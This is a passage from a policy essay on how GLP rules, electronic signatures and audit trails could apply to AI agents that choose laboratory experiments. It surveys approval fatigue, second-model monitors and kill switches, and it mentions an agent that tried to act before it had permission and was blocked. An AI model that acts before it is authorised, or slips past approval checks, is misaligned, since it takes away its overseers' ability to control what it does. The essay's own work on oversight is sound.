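European regulators have drafted a stricter position in Annex 22, which would supplement Annex 11, the general annex on computerised systems. The draft requires a model to give identical outputs for identical inputs, so it excludes generative AI and large language models from critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. That reason is weaker now that a laboratory can run an open language model that gives identical outputs, but the draft excludes language models by name, so such a model would still not qualify. For less critical work, qualified staff must take responsibility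 for checking that the output is suitable.

The exclusion may not last. Bhandari reports that a 2025 consultation drew about 1,300 comments and that the EMA found support for allowing generative AI. The EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* describes a workshop the agency held on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to consider what safeguards would be needed. The agency asked experts how to validate models that adapt, how to keep safeguards effective after a model update, and how manufacturers could track changes made by cloud suppliers. It also asked whether some critical decisions should stay off limits to generative AI whatever the safeguards.

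The inspectors' work plan, summarised in GMP Publishing's *EMA*, targets the last quarter of 2026 for both annexes. Annex 22 was still a draft in early November. Even a final version would not bind a GLP laboratory, although its provisions on test data and change control would be a useful model.

The Swiss guideline fits GLP laboratories most closely of all these texts, though it is advice rather than law and deals with software in general. It warns that changing software without assessing the effect on existing data can make those data unreadable. It also distinguishes an audit trail, which covers changes to data, from a log file, which lists everything that happens on a system. AGIT considers the log file helpful for tracing activities but "not a GLP requirement". Under this guideline, a laboratory could keep a complete audit trail of its measurements without logging its agent's actions,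 unless it treated the agent's prompts and responses as raw data.

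## Who reviews the record and who answers for the experiment

Even a complete log of a well-tested agent doesn't establish who is responsible for what the agent did. In a GLP study, people take on that responsibility by signing. The record can list an agent as having chosen an experiment, but a person has to sign for it.

### What a signature commits a person to

Part 11, reprinted in FDA's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures*, defines an electronic signature as symbols that an individual adopts as the legally binding equivalent of a handwritten signature. It is often a user name and password entered when signing. The signed record must include the signer's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. If the chemist signed the grant for the 96-experiment screen with the meaning "approval", they accepted the grant's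 limits, whereas a signature marked "review" on the agent's log would mean only that they had checked the log.

Each signature belongs to one individual, and the laboratory may never reassign it. The laboratory must verify the person's identity before issuing a signature. It must also link each signature to its record, so that nobody can copy the signature onto another record by ordinary means.

In the preamble to the final rule, FDA (1997) explained that these controls were meant to make it hard for a signer to claim that they never signed, that they signed a different record, or that someone altered the record afterwards. The agency did not require an absolute guarantee against such claims.

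Under the OECD principles, the study director signs the final report of a GLP study to accept responsibility for the validity of the data, according to FDA's *Organization & Personnel*, a side-by-side comparison of American and OECD rules. The director must also ensure that the laboratory has validated the computer systems used in the study. A director who let an AI agent choose experiments would therefore be responsible for both the resulting data and the decision to rely on the agent. The quality assurance unit also signs a statement about the inspections it made, but this does not relieve the director of responsibility.

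### Why an agent cannot sign

A laboratory can log an agent as the source of an instruction, much as a clinical trial logs an ECG machine as the source of a reading. But FDA reserves signing for an "individual". Part 11 does not define the word, but its provisions on handwriting and on verifying a signer's identity make sense only for a human. An agent could not be the study director either, because FDA requires the director to be a scientist or other professional with suitable education, training and experience.

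The cryptographic signatures on a chain of grants do not change this. Part 11 treats a digital signature as one kind of electronic signature, so it too must belong to an individual. When a lead agent's harness signs a grant for a sub-agent, the signature is useful evidence of where the instruction came from, but it does not count as an electronic signature under Part 11.

Letting the agent sign with the chemist's password would break the rule that only a signature's owner may use it. The record would also falsely show that the chemist, who was asleep at the time, had approved acetonitrile at 120 °C at 2:14 in the morning.

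Part 11 holds people accountable for their signatures to deter falsification. No penalty could have deterred the AI agent run that selected experiment 37, which had ended by morning.

The 1997 preamble also bears on whether the audit trail has to cover an agent's actions. FDA wanted the trail to show "who did what, wrote what, and when", and gave starting a manufacturing sequence and turning off an alarm as examples of operator actions that need an entry. But its main concern at the time was the integrity of human actions. It left audit trails of device operations for later, and said it would propose changes if experience showed a need. This gives some support to a laboratory that reads "operator" as covering only people, although FDA's reason for wanting these actions recorded applies just as well when software starts the sequence or turns off the alarm.

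### The Purolea letter

The FDA has already warned one company that relied on AI agents and did not check their work. *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the warning letter of 2 April, followed an October 2025 inspection of a small manufacturer in Livonia, Michigan. The company made homeopathic products, including two sold for shingles and genital herpes. Inspectors found insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes.

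Purolea told the inspectors that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. The agents had written its drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records, which set out how to make each product. When the inspectors pointed out that the company had distributed drugs without first validating its manufacturing process, Purolea replied that it had not known this was required because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

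FDA did not accept this as an excuse. It cited Purolea for failing to review the documents the agents had written. Under 21 CFR 211.22(c), a manufacturer's quality unit must approve or reject procedures and specifications. FDA also cited section 211.100 for the missing process validation. Purolea had stopped making drugs by then. If it resumes production and uses AI for this kind of work, "an authorized human representative" of its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an agent. FDA based this requirement on section 501(a)(2)(B) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which treats a drug as adulterated if its manufacture does not conform to CGMP.

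Eglovitch (2026) interviewed the lawyer Kalie Richardson for *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*. Richardson did not think the FDA objected to drafting documents with AI. She thought the problem was that nobody had reviewed drafts that were completely wrong, and nobody at the company knew enough to notice. She also observed that the letter addressed the agents' outputs but not their inputs.

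The case is a limited precedent for laboratories. It concerned drug manufacturing documents under CGMP, not the choice of experiments, and the FDA did not ask Purolea to log prompts or model versions. Most of the violations would have been violations without AI. But the FDA needed no new rule to deal with the agents, because the quality unit already had a duty to approve procedures, whoever or whatever wrote them. A study director's duty to approve a protocol should work the same way if an agent drafts it.

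### Ninety-six approvals a day

If a laboratory applied the Purolea demand to experiments and had a person approve every choice its agent made, reviewing 96 choices a day at three minutes each would take 4.8 hours. Only 32 of those choices would fall within an eight-hour working day, so the laboratory would have to pay for night shifts or leave the equipment idle until morning.

Reviewers would also miss things. The largest test comes from software development, where coding agents ask for permission before running commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Early in a session, testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more requests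 they stopped about 5 percent. A chemist approving an experiment every 15 minutes would reach the fiftieth request in 12.5 hours.

Anthropic sells the product and used the study to justify replacing human approval with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less than a chemist would about a vial in the chemist's own laboratory, but they knew that someone was evaluating them. The company also found that real users approve 97 percent of requests, although most of these are probably harmless.

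Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), which draws on research into this bias, points out that approving agents' actions is also difficult because the action itself may not include the information a person needs. "Heat vial 37 to 120 °C" is a routine instruction for a solvent that boils at 150 °C. To recognize when the instruction is dangerous, the chemist would need to know that the vial was sealed and held acetonitrile, and at what temperature acetonitrile boils.

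Many permission requests leave out this kind of context. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most requests in working products show only a raw command on a single line, and that proposed plans and file edits come with the fullest information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weak user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems that agents caused with users' files. In 80, the users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests a session. In 31, the request did not make clear what the command would do.

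An auditor should therefore be careful when interpreting a long series of approvals. They may reflect habit, tiredness or a deadline instead of growing trust, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners. Part 11 makes repeated signing easier by letting a person sign with only one part of their credentials, such as the password, after the first signature in an unbroken session. The chemist could therefore sign for 32 experiments in a few minutes without reading any of them.

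### Reviewing fewer decisions

A laboratory can avoid reviewing every experiment in several ways. The times below assume three minutes for each decision that a person looks at.

| Method | Chemist's time | What would have happened to experiment 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every experiment | 4.8 hours a day | The chemist would have had to be awake, and might have approved it anyway |
| Approve limits, then only exceptions | Time to set the limits, then 3 minutes per exception | The existing grant would have let it through; a boiling-point limit would have stopped it |
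| Check a random 10 of each day's 96 | 30 minutes a day | A 10 percent chance that the chemist would read it, after the vial had burst |
| Have a second model check every choice | 3 minutes for each choice it refers to the chemist | The second model might have stopped it, if it considered the boiling point |

People may not use the opportunity to set limits on an agent in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading bank records or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action. For a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user. The third group set a rule of "allow",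 "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action before the day began.

The group with advance rules blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions, about 40 percent, compared with 60 percent in the group that reviewed every action and 54 percent in the group with the model. The difference from the model group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants with advance rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, 133 had a person's approval. Participants reported a high sense of control under all three designs.

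For the chemist, this suggests that a dangerous combination belongs under "never". If the harness had woken the chemist at 2:14 to ask about experiment 37, and the chemist had sleepily approved it, the vial would still have burst. However, Yan's participants spent a few minutes on everyday errands, and a chemist writing limits for a familiar reaction may be more decisive. Anthropic's users rejected 39 percent of its agent's plans but only 3 percent of its individual requests. This is some evidence that people examine plans more closely, though the plans may also have been worse than the requests.

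Reviewing a random sample of choices can reveal a recurring fault, but it cannot prevent an accident, because the experiment is over by the time anyone reads the record. If five of a day's 96 choices had the same fault, a sample of ten would include at least one of them 43 percent of the time. Sampling ten choices a day over seven such days would raise the chance to 98 percent.

In Anthropic's test, a second model stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89 percent), far more than people did. People stopped only six that the model missed, so using both checks would have raised the total to 943. A laboratory should not expect the same rate in chemistry, where the second model may lack the same information as the first. Two models can also miss the same problem, as the two that checked the X-ray audit apparently did. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production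 systems.

The second model's result should be recorded as an automatic check, alongside the range check, because a model cannot sign as a reviewer or an approver. The quality assurance unit faces a related problem if it uses AI to read logs. FDA requires the unit to be independent of the "personnel" who run a study, but does not mention software. The unit would satisfy that wording even if its reviewing agent ran on the same model as the laboratory's agent, but the two agents might overlook the same mistakes.

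In drug manufacturing, FDA expects whoever reviews a record to review the audit trail of changes to its data at the same time. Where CGMP sets no review frequency, the company sets one based on the risk, and it must be able to prove that its review is reliable. A laboratory could test its own review with a method borrowed from Anthropic. Each month it would add a few dangerous proposals to the chemist's queue, mark them in the log, block them from reaching the equipment, and count how many the chemist refused. If the chemist caught only three out of 20, the laboratory would know that an "approved" entry in the log was weak evidence that a proposal was safe.

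For the chemist's screen, I expect the best results from firm limits in software, a second model that can refer unusual choices, and a small daily sample.

### One approval for a whole campaign

The Toronto laboratory built a working version of approval by limits, and Liu and colleagues published the design on 20 November 2026. The researcher tells the agent what the campaign is for, and the agent drafts the limits, which appear on a card with buttons to approve or deny. The agent can submit nothing under the campaign until the researcher approves. After that, it needs no further permission, but software checks every request against the approved limits.

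The researcher has three other controls. A switch turns the agent's permission to act on or off, a stop button cancels the agent's current work, and an emergency stop blocks all new submissions until a person releases it. The agent cannot approve its own campaign, delete records or change the history of its tool calls. Entries in the laboratory's database name both the agent and the project's owner, so the record distinguishes the agent that made the choice from the person responsible.

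In the test, the agent measured a plate of 28 samples that people had prepared, to find which of six oxidant systems produced the most orange dye. It correctly picked potassium permanganate, and a separate analysis of the data gave the same result. Three organic chemists agreed with the agent's identification of the product, and the laboratory confirmed it with a reference sample. The agent also noticed that two samples had probably failed to transfer. Early on, it tried to start a measurement before the researcher had switched on its permission to act. The software blocked the attempt, and the agent posted a request for the researcher instead.

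The campaign covered every sample, so only later replays of the stored data could show how well the agent chose among them. Liu and colleagues ran 23 replays. Every replay with at least eight measurements found the best sample, whereas eight random picks would include it only 29 percent of the time. Random picking is a weak baseline, however, since an ordinary optimiser would also beat it.

These results are encouraging about oversight, but they come from one plate and one instrument. Nobody used the stop button or the emergency stop during the campaign, so both remain untested. Neither would interrupt a measurement already running. That does little harm when the instrument is analysing a finished sample, but a heating block would need a stop that cuts the power.

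A laboratory should also keep any request to change the limits, such as the one that raised the injection limit outside the approval step. In drug manufacturing, FDA treats an email that authorises the release of a batch as a record it may inspect, and a chat message telling an agent to exceed its approved limit is a similar kind of authorisation.

### Who answers for experiment 37

The record of experiment 37 shows most of the facts. The chemist set the goal of the highest yield, and the task did not mention pressure. The chemist also signed the grant, which allowed the agent to use acetonitrile at up to 120 °C without anyone approving individual experiments. The agent made the choice within those limits.

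The record shows that the agent received no boiling points, but it does not show what the chemist was thinking. A trained chemist could be expected to know that acetonitrile boils well below 120 °C, but perhaps this one never considered the two limits together, or assumed that the harness would block a dangerous combination.

The record also shows when someone could have intervened. The instruction waited in the queue for a little over eight minutes before the heating block accepted it, and the block read 120 °C about 15 minutes after that. Anyone with access to the queue could presumably have cancelled the run during the wait, and anyone in the room could have switched off the block later. But nobody was there, and the harness sent no alert because nothing had broken its rules.

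All of this describes causes. Assigning responsibility also requires deciding who had a duty to act differently, and a log cannot establish that. GLP sets some of these duties in advance. As study director, the chemist would have to answer for the conduct of the study, document the burst vial and see to the correction. These duties come with being the study's single point of control, so they apply even if the chemist did nothing wrong.

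The laboratory's management has other duties. FDA requires managers to ensure that staff, equipment and methods are available as scheduled, and that staff clearly understand their functions. The OECD adds a duty to establish procedures that keep computer systems validated and suitable for their purpose. If managers had told the chemist to run the screen overnight without cover, or bought the harness without asking whether it checked for pressure, they would share responsibility.

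The law and the laboratory's own policies determine whether the chemist was negligent, whether the employer should discipline anyone, and who pays for the damage. The log shows that the version changed, but whether the supplier owed the laboratory a warning depends on their contract. The laboratory could settle some of these questions before a screen begins by naming who is responsible for the limits, who decides what to do after a model update, and who responds to an alarm at night.

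### Blaming the nearest person

One objection is that a detailed log mostly helps an organisation blame whoever stood closest to the machine. The agent cannot be punished and the supplier is far away, but the chemist's name is on the grant. Requiring the chemist to approve every step would make this worse, because the laboratory could then hold the chemist responsible for an accident that the approval did nothing to prevent. The log would show that the chemist approved the eightieth experiment of the day, but by that point the testers in Anthropic's study were missing about 95 percent of dangerous commands.

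The objection is a good reason not to use approvals of that kind, but a weaker argument against keeping the log, because a less detailed record would be less fair to the chemist. If the laboratory recorded only the login, the chemist would appear to have chosen acetonitrile. The fuller record shows that the agent chose it, that the model had just changed, and that the software let the instruction through. If it also includes what the chemist saw on the screen and how many requests had come before, it can show that nobody could have reviewed them all properly.

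In the Purolea case, FDA wrote to the company's owner and president that she was responsible for the quality of its drugs regardless of any agreements with contractors. GLP likewise places duties on management as well as on the study director, so an inspector has reason to look at managers as well as the person who clicked the button.

That protection depends on what goes into the log, which managers usually decide. A log of the agent's choices and the chemist's approvals could leave out a manager's decision to run at night without staff or refusal to pay for a pressure sensor. Managers should therefore sign such decisions into the same record, with their names, the date and the meaning of the signature, as the chemist did with the grant.

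## Whether the rules work and how far they could reach

Keeping GLP-style records of AI agents' decisions adds work for a laboratory, so it helps to know whether the rules have worked in the studies they already cover. Most of the evidence comes from inspections and detected frauds, which don't show how many frauds the rules prevented.

### What inspectors find

The FDA inspects few GLP laboratories. The FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics* lists 155 GLP inspections over five fiscal years, 44 of them in 2024. The pandemic lowered the earlier counts. Ninety-one of the 155 inspections (59 percent) led to no action, 54 (35 percent) to voluntary correction and 10 (6 percent) to official action. In 1984, the FDA reported that 72 percent of inspections had found few or no substantial deviations. The recent results are no better, but the categories differ, and the agency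 may now pick laboratories it already has doubts about. The metrics do not count disqualifications, the FDA's strongest penalty.

Common findings include missing standard procedures, poorly calibrated equipment, and departures from the protocol that nobody authorised or documented. Quality assurance units also failed to notice such departures. Laboratories that struggle to document the changes people make would find it even harder to document those of an agent that changes its plan several times a night.

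The FDA does refuse data from testing laboratories. In September 2024 it sent warning letters to two Chinese laboratories over poor oversight and animal care. In March 2025 the FDA (2025) announced that one of them, Mid-Link, had copied results from another study or created false or otherwise invalid data. The agency will reject every study from that facility until the firm fixes the problem. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reports later letters to several more Chinese firms. These laboratories test medical devices. The false results did not necessarily come from GLP studies, because device makers also hire such firms for performance tests.

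The FDA reached its finding about Mid-Link by analysing data. Copied results can look sound in one study's file, and the copying may show up only when someone compares several studies. The same would be true if an agent reused old measurements in a new campaign.

There is more evidence from drug manufacturing, but it is less direct. The FDA wrote its 2018 data-integrity guidance because recent inspections had found more lapses. These had led to warning letters, import alerts and consent decrees, which are court-enforced settlements (Mezher, 2018, *Data Integrity Q&A*). Part 11 had by then been in force for two decades, so the rule alone had not been enough to prevent lapses. The increase may partly reflect closer inspection.

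Scott Gottlieb, then FDA commissioner, said that some lapses came from deception but more from inadequate processes and systems. Agents are likely to cause lapses of the second kind. For example, if a harness drops half of a long prompt before saving it, an investigator loses that evidence even though nobody meant to hide it.

### Six years of altered calibrations

At a laboratory in Riccarton, Scotland, Steven Eaton used liquid chromatography to measure drug concentrations in blood. Chemistry World's *Altered liquid chromatography results at Scottish site* reports that he added extra blank washes when he calibrated the instrument, then left them out when he ran the test samples. This made the method appear to work when it might not have.

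Eaton began faking data in 2003, two years before the drug-development firm Aptuit bought the site. About six years later, a supervisor noticed irregularities during quality control procedures, according to The Conversation's *UK researcher sentenced to three months jail for faking data*. Aptuit told the UK medicines regulator, which spent two and a half years investigating hundreds of safety studies. In 2013 Eaton became the first person convicted under Britain's current GLP regulations, and a court sentenced him to three months in prison.

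Eaton's fraud went unnoticed for six years, which a critic could fairly hold against GLP. The regulator told Chemistry World that its inspections suggested such conduct was very rare, but inspections are a weak guide to how common a fraud is if it can stay hidden for that long. In GLP's favour, an internal check eventually caught Eaton, and investigators could work out the damage from the surviving records. An experiment that had passed as a success had failed, and several medicines reached the market late, but the results of the affected clinical trials were still valid. At Industrial Bio-Test, by contrast, the FDA could not establish how many animals had been in one study.

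The director of another GLP laboratory told Chemistry World that modern instruments have built-in audit trails, which make this kind of alteration hard. An audit trail would have listed the extra washes, but each wash is a normal operation, so someone would still have had to compare the calibration sequence with the sample sequence. In an agent-run laboratory, a program could make that comparison after every run.

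### Bisphenol A

A study can have flawless records and still be bad science. The best-known argument about this concerned bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in hard plastic bottles and food-can linings that acts like a weak oestrogen. The FDA and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had judged current exposure safe, mainly because of a few industry-funded GLP studies. Myers, vom Saal and colleagues objected in *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* (2008) that the agencies had set aside hundreds of academic studies reporting harm at low doses, mostly because those studies had not followed GLP. They argued that GLP governs record-keeping and does not ensure that a test is well designed, sensitive or up to date.

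Myers and colleagues mainly criticised a mouse study that Rochelle Tyl had directed at RTI International, a research institute in North Carolina. Besides BPA, Tyl's team tested estradiol, a natural oestrogen, as a positive control, a treatment that should produce an effect if the test works. Estradiol produced an effect at about 0.1 mg per kilogram of body weight a day. Myers and colleagues cited earlier work in which BPA was about 1,000 times weaker than oestrogens of this kind. They reasoned that mice that needed 0.1 mg of estradiol would need between 10 and 100 mg of BPA, so the study could not have detected harm at the far lower doses people are exposed to. They also noted that the untreated mice's prostates weighed over 70 mg, compared with about 40 mg elsewhere, and suspected that staff had weighed other tissue as well.

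Tyl (2009), in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation*, replied that the mice had also responded to less estradiol and the team had chosen the higher dose because it gave the fullest range of effects. Microscope slides showed no extra tissue. Her study had 28 mice of each sex per group, whereas the study that first linked low doses of BPA to enlarged prostates had six or seven males per group. Two larger attempts to repeat that result had failed, but Myers and colleagues did not accept those either, because the positive control had shown no effect in them.

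vom Saal and Myers (2010), in *Good Laboratory Practices Are Not Synonymous with Good Scientific Practices*, found three different ages for one group of mice: about 14 weeks in the published paper, 24 weeks in Tyl's testimony to an FDA panel and 18 weeks in her commentary. Tyl (2010), in *Good Laboratory Practices*, answered that the 14-week figure was approximate. She added that in 2009 FDA auditors spent 11 days inspecting the records of her rat and mouse studies, with no study findings.

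Both accounts can be right, because the laboratory could have recorded every birth and death correctly while the paper and the testimony reported the ages carelessly. A clean audit is good evidence about the records, but it cannot show whether the mice were sensitive enough.

Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2009) also reported, in *Good Laboratory Practices*, that burning polycarbonate had released BPA into the RTI laboratory about three years before the experiments. If some BPA remained, the untreated mice had been exposed too. An event like that could affect a study without appearing anywhere in its raw data.

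Both sides had interests to defend. The chemical industry had paid for Tyl's BPA research, and vom Saal's laboratory had produced some of the low-dose findings in dispute. But they agreed on more than their tone suggests. Becker, Janus and colleagues, who worked for industry associations, accepted in *Good Laboratory Practices and Safety Assessments* (2009) that GLP should not be the only criterion for using a study. They wanted GLP studies to carry more weight because regulators can examine all the raw data, while a journal's reviewers normally see only a summary. Myers and colleagues did not want industry to stop following GLP.

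EFSA later gave academic studies a larger role. Its plain-language summary (*PLS*) describes a re-evaluation that included many non-standard studies. In 2023 that re-evaluation led EFSA to cut the tolerable daily intake of BPA from 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight to 0.2 nanograms, a factor of 20,000. The new limit was based on an increase in one type of immune cell in mice. In a joint report with EFSA, the EMA (2023) did not dispute that the cells had increased, but doubted that the increase causes disease in people. The German risk-assessment institute BfR also questioned whether the increase was relevant to humans. Better laboratory records would not have settled this disagreement, because it was about what the increase means for human health.

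The same limit applies to agents. If the chemist's instrument cannot distinguish the product from a by-product, the agent could run 96 experiments making more of the by-product, and the log would still accurately record what the agent proposed and what the instrument read. A journal that trusted the result more because of the log would make the mistake that Myers and colleagues accused the FDA of.

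### What the FDA stopped enforcing in 2003

Part 11 took effect in August 1997, and within six years the FDA had decided not to enforce some of its best-known provisions. FDA's *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2003) attributes the decision to complaints that some readings of the rule would restrict useful technology, cost far more than expected, and discourage innovation without much benefit to public health. Most concerned validation, audit trails, record retention, copying and computer systems older than the rule.

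The FDA first narrowed Part 11's coverage to records that another FDA rule requires or that a company submits to the agency. Part 11 does not cover a record that a company uses only to prepare a submission, unless another rule requires the company to keep it. For the records still covered, the FDA said it did not intend to enforce Part 11's own requirements for validation, audit trails, retention and copying. It would still enforce the controls on access, authority, training and signatures.

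The underlying rules stayed in force, including section 58.130(e) of the GLP rule, which the guidance cites as an example. A GLP laboratory must therefore still document its changes, even if the FDA would not take action against it for lacking an automatic audit trail. PharmTech's *End 21 CFR Part 11 Controversy and Confusion* reports that many in the industry welcomed the draft of this policy because they expected it to reduce their compliance burden.

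The FDA described the policy as temporary and expected to revise Part 11. More than 20 years later, the audit-trail clause still has its original wording and the guidance still stands. For an agent-run laboratory, Part 11 is therefore weaker in practice than its text suggests. It covers an agent's prompts only if another rule, such as Part 58, requires the laboratory to keep them. Under Part 58, that depends on whether the prompts count as raw data.

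The FDA recommended that companies use a documented risk assessment to decide where to keep audit trails. It said audit trails are especially suitable where people create, change or delete required records in their normal work. It gave validating a word processor used only to write standard procedures as an example of wasted effort.

A requirement to log everything that every AI agent in a laboratory does would probably meet the same resistance. An agent that tidies a reference list does not need the same record as one that controls a heating block. A narrower requirement could cover only agents that choose experiments or send commands to equipment, and be limited to the few records an investigator would need. This would give laboratories less reason to oppose the requirement and regulators less reason to stop enforcing it.

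### Exploratory work

Agents make most of their decisions in work that GLP does not cover. The GLP rule, Part 58, reprinted in the University of Georgia's *Nonclinical Laboratory Studies*, applies to experiments meant to determine whether a product is safe. It excludes "basic exploratory studies" of whether a substance has any potential use, and studies of its physical or chemical characteristics. The rule therefore does not cover the search for a drug candidate, a better catalyst or a higher yield.

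This exclusion makes sense because GLP's purpose is to protect people who rely on safety data. If an agent wrongly decides that a compound is promising, the company loses money, but a GLP study will still test whether the compound is safe before patients take it. GLP was not written to protect the people in the laboratory, and experiment 37 burst a vial in a screen whose results no regulator would have read. Extending the records to exploratory work would give them a new purpose, finding out who or what caused an accident or made something dangerous.

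It would also require a new means of enforcement. Companies follow GLP because the FDA can refuse a study they have paid for. Elsewhere, some other body would need to control something laboratories want and be willing to withhold it.

| Body | What it could refuse | When it could act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research funder | Grant money | Before and during a project | Cannot reach privately funded work |
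| Journal | Publication | After the work | Never sees most experiments |
| Biosafety committee | Permission for certain biological work | Before the work | Would not cover a chemical screen |
| Cloud laboratory | Use of its instruments | At each command | Customers can go elsewhere |
| Insurer | Cover, or payment of a claim | At renewal or after an accident | Cares mainly about insured losses |

Funders have the broadest reach in universities. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) already requires any institution that accepts its funds for recombinant DNA research to apply the agency's biosafety guidelines to all such research, including projects that others pay for. The NIH has not done the same for GLP. Vom Saal and Myers wrote that NIH-funded research rarely follows GLP, which they called costly.

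The NIH guidelines also require institutions to have biosafety committees, which review certain experiments before they begin. A committee could ask which agent will choose the experiments and what limits it will have, and could require a log as a condition of approval. This would resemble GLP protocol approval but would cover only biological hazards.

Journals would find it harder to check the logs. Becker and colleagues point out that peer reviewers do not examine laboratory records or raw data. A journal that asked for an agent's log might therefore confirm only that a file existed. Requiring laboratories to deposit hashes of their logs with an outside service while the work is under way could be more useful. Leading medical journals have had a similar rule since 2005, requiring researchers to register clinical trials publicly before enrolling patients.

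A cloud laboratory, which runs experiments for customers who control them remotely, could act sooner than any of the others because it can refuse a single command. It knows the customer's account, the command and the measurement, but it learns the prompt and model version only if the customer sends them. Under section 58.10 of Part 58, a sponsor that hires a contractor for part of a GLP study must tell the contractor that the rules apply. A cloud laboratory could adapt this rule by requiring customers to declare which agent and model version will send the commands, and rejecting commands that arrive without this information.

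Insurers have a financial interest in learning what caused an accident. An insurer could offer lower premiums to laboratories that keep agent logs, or require a log before paying a claim. It would need data on accidents involving agents to set a fair premium, and those data are likely to be scarce while laboratories that use agents are new.

Funders and cloud laboratories could together impose logging rules on much academic and outsourced work, but not on a company that funds its own research and does it in its own laboratories. For such a company, the rules would realistically have to come from its insurer or from legislation.

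### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is a general law that requires logging, but it would cover few laboratory agents. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Providers and the organisations that use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, whereas GLP laboratories usually keep records for years. Article 12 does not require logs to include the options an agent considered or its reasons for choosing one.

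An agent that picks solvents is unlikely to count as high-risk under the Act, which lists certain systems for hiring, education, credit and policing, but not systems for choosing laboratory experiments. AI safety components in some regulated products also count as high-risk, so a safety device on a piece of equipment could qualify even if the agent that decides what the equipment does would not.

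The Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A laboratory's own purpose-built agent might qualify. A general commercial model would not, because people use it for many other things, but falling outside the exemption would not make it high-risk.

Even the duties that do apply have not yet taken effect. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Laboratories cannot rely on this law to require traceable agents before those dates, or at any time for exploratory work.

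### Cost, secrecy and misplaced trust

Small laboratories have good reason to worry about cost. A university group may have no quality assurance unit, archivist or programmer. Storing an agent's prompts costs little, but someone has to connect the recorder to each instrument and read the log. Checking ten decisions a day at three minutes each takes 125 hours over 250 working days, or about three weeks of one person's work.

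Groups could share some of this work. Open-source recorders spread the cost of programming, and two groups could inspect each other's logs. The remaining cost might be too high for a group with one inexpensive robot. Such a group could use a statistical optimiser instead of a language model, and would then have much less to record.

Companies will object to sharing confidential prompts. A funder or insurer could leave the prompts at the laboratory, hold only their hashes, and ask for the prompts after an accident or a complaint. If the laboratory had lost or destroyed them, the hashes would still prove that a record had existed. A contract could let the insurer refuse a claim if the laboratory failed to produce the prompts.

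Some logs would be dangerous if misused. An agent that works with toxins or pathogens may record detailed methods, failed attempts and the reasons they failed. Someone trying to copy the work might learn more from these records than from a published paper, and a searchable archive would put them all in one place. Such experiments should still be logged, because they are the ones an investigator would most need to trace.

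A better approach is to split the record. The ordinary log would contain the time, the agent, the model version, the hazard class and a hash of the full text. The full text would go into an encrypted store that two named people have to open together. If the laboratory used a hosted model, the provider might hold another copy, so the contract would have to specify how long the provider may keep it and who may read it. Splitting the record slows an investigation, which is acceptable for this kind of work but not for a routine yield screen.

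Another objection is that compliance can replace judgment, and the BPA dispute is the best evidence for it. According to Myers and colleagues, regulators treated GLP as a shortcut for deciding which studies to believe. A busy manager could treat a complete agent log the same way and stop asking whether the experiments made sense. Inspections may encourage this, because a missing procedure is easier to find than a badly designed study.

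Reviewers can reduce the risk by judging the science before they look at the log. A complete log would make a study eligible for consideration but earn it no extra credit. Becker and colleagues reasonably argue that available raw data deserve some weight, but this applies mainly when somebody examines the data.

### Matching the record to the hazard

Most of these objections lose force if the requirements increase with the danger of the work. One possible scheme has three levels.

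| Level | Example | Record | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Measuring finished dye samples | Prompt, response, model version and command | Only after a problem |
| Medium | Heating solvents in sealed vials | All nine fields of the decision record, with outside time stamps | Software limits and a daily sample |
| High | Work with pathogens, explosives or very toxic compounds | The same, with the full text in a restricted store | A person approves every change to the limits; outsiders inspect |

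Even the lowest level includes the prompt and model version, because they are easy to save and may be impossible to recover later. Only the higher levels require much staff time or outside inspection. A safety study for the FDA would have to follow GLP whatever its level.

The laboratory should set the level by the most dangerous experiment that the agent's permissions allow. The chemist's screen began with toluene at 80 °C, well below its boiling point of about 111 °C, and might have looked like low-hazard work. But the agent's permissions also allowed acetonitrile at 120 °C. If the chemist had classified the screen by its early experiments, the laboratory would have kept only the lightest record of the one that burst. Setting the level by permissions also gives chemists a reason to narrow the agent's limits, since they may then qualify for a lighter record.

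Parts of this scheme already exist. Biosafety rules sort laboratories into four levels according to the organisms they handle and the work they do. The FDA tied audit trails to risk in 2003, and its 2025 draft guidance on AI also ties the evidence behind a model to risk. Kalinin and colleagues propose recording reasons only for consequential choices, which is the closest of these to a rule for laboratory agents. None of them bases the content of an agent's log on the hazard of the experiments the agent may choose.

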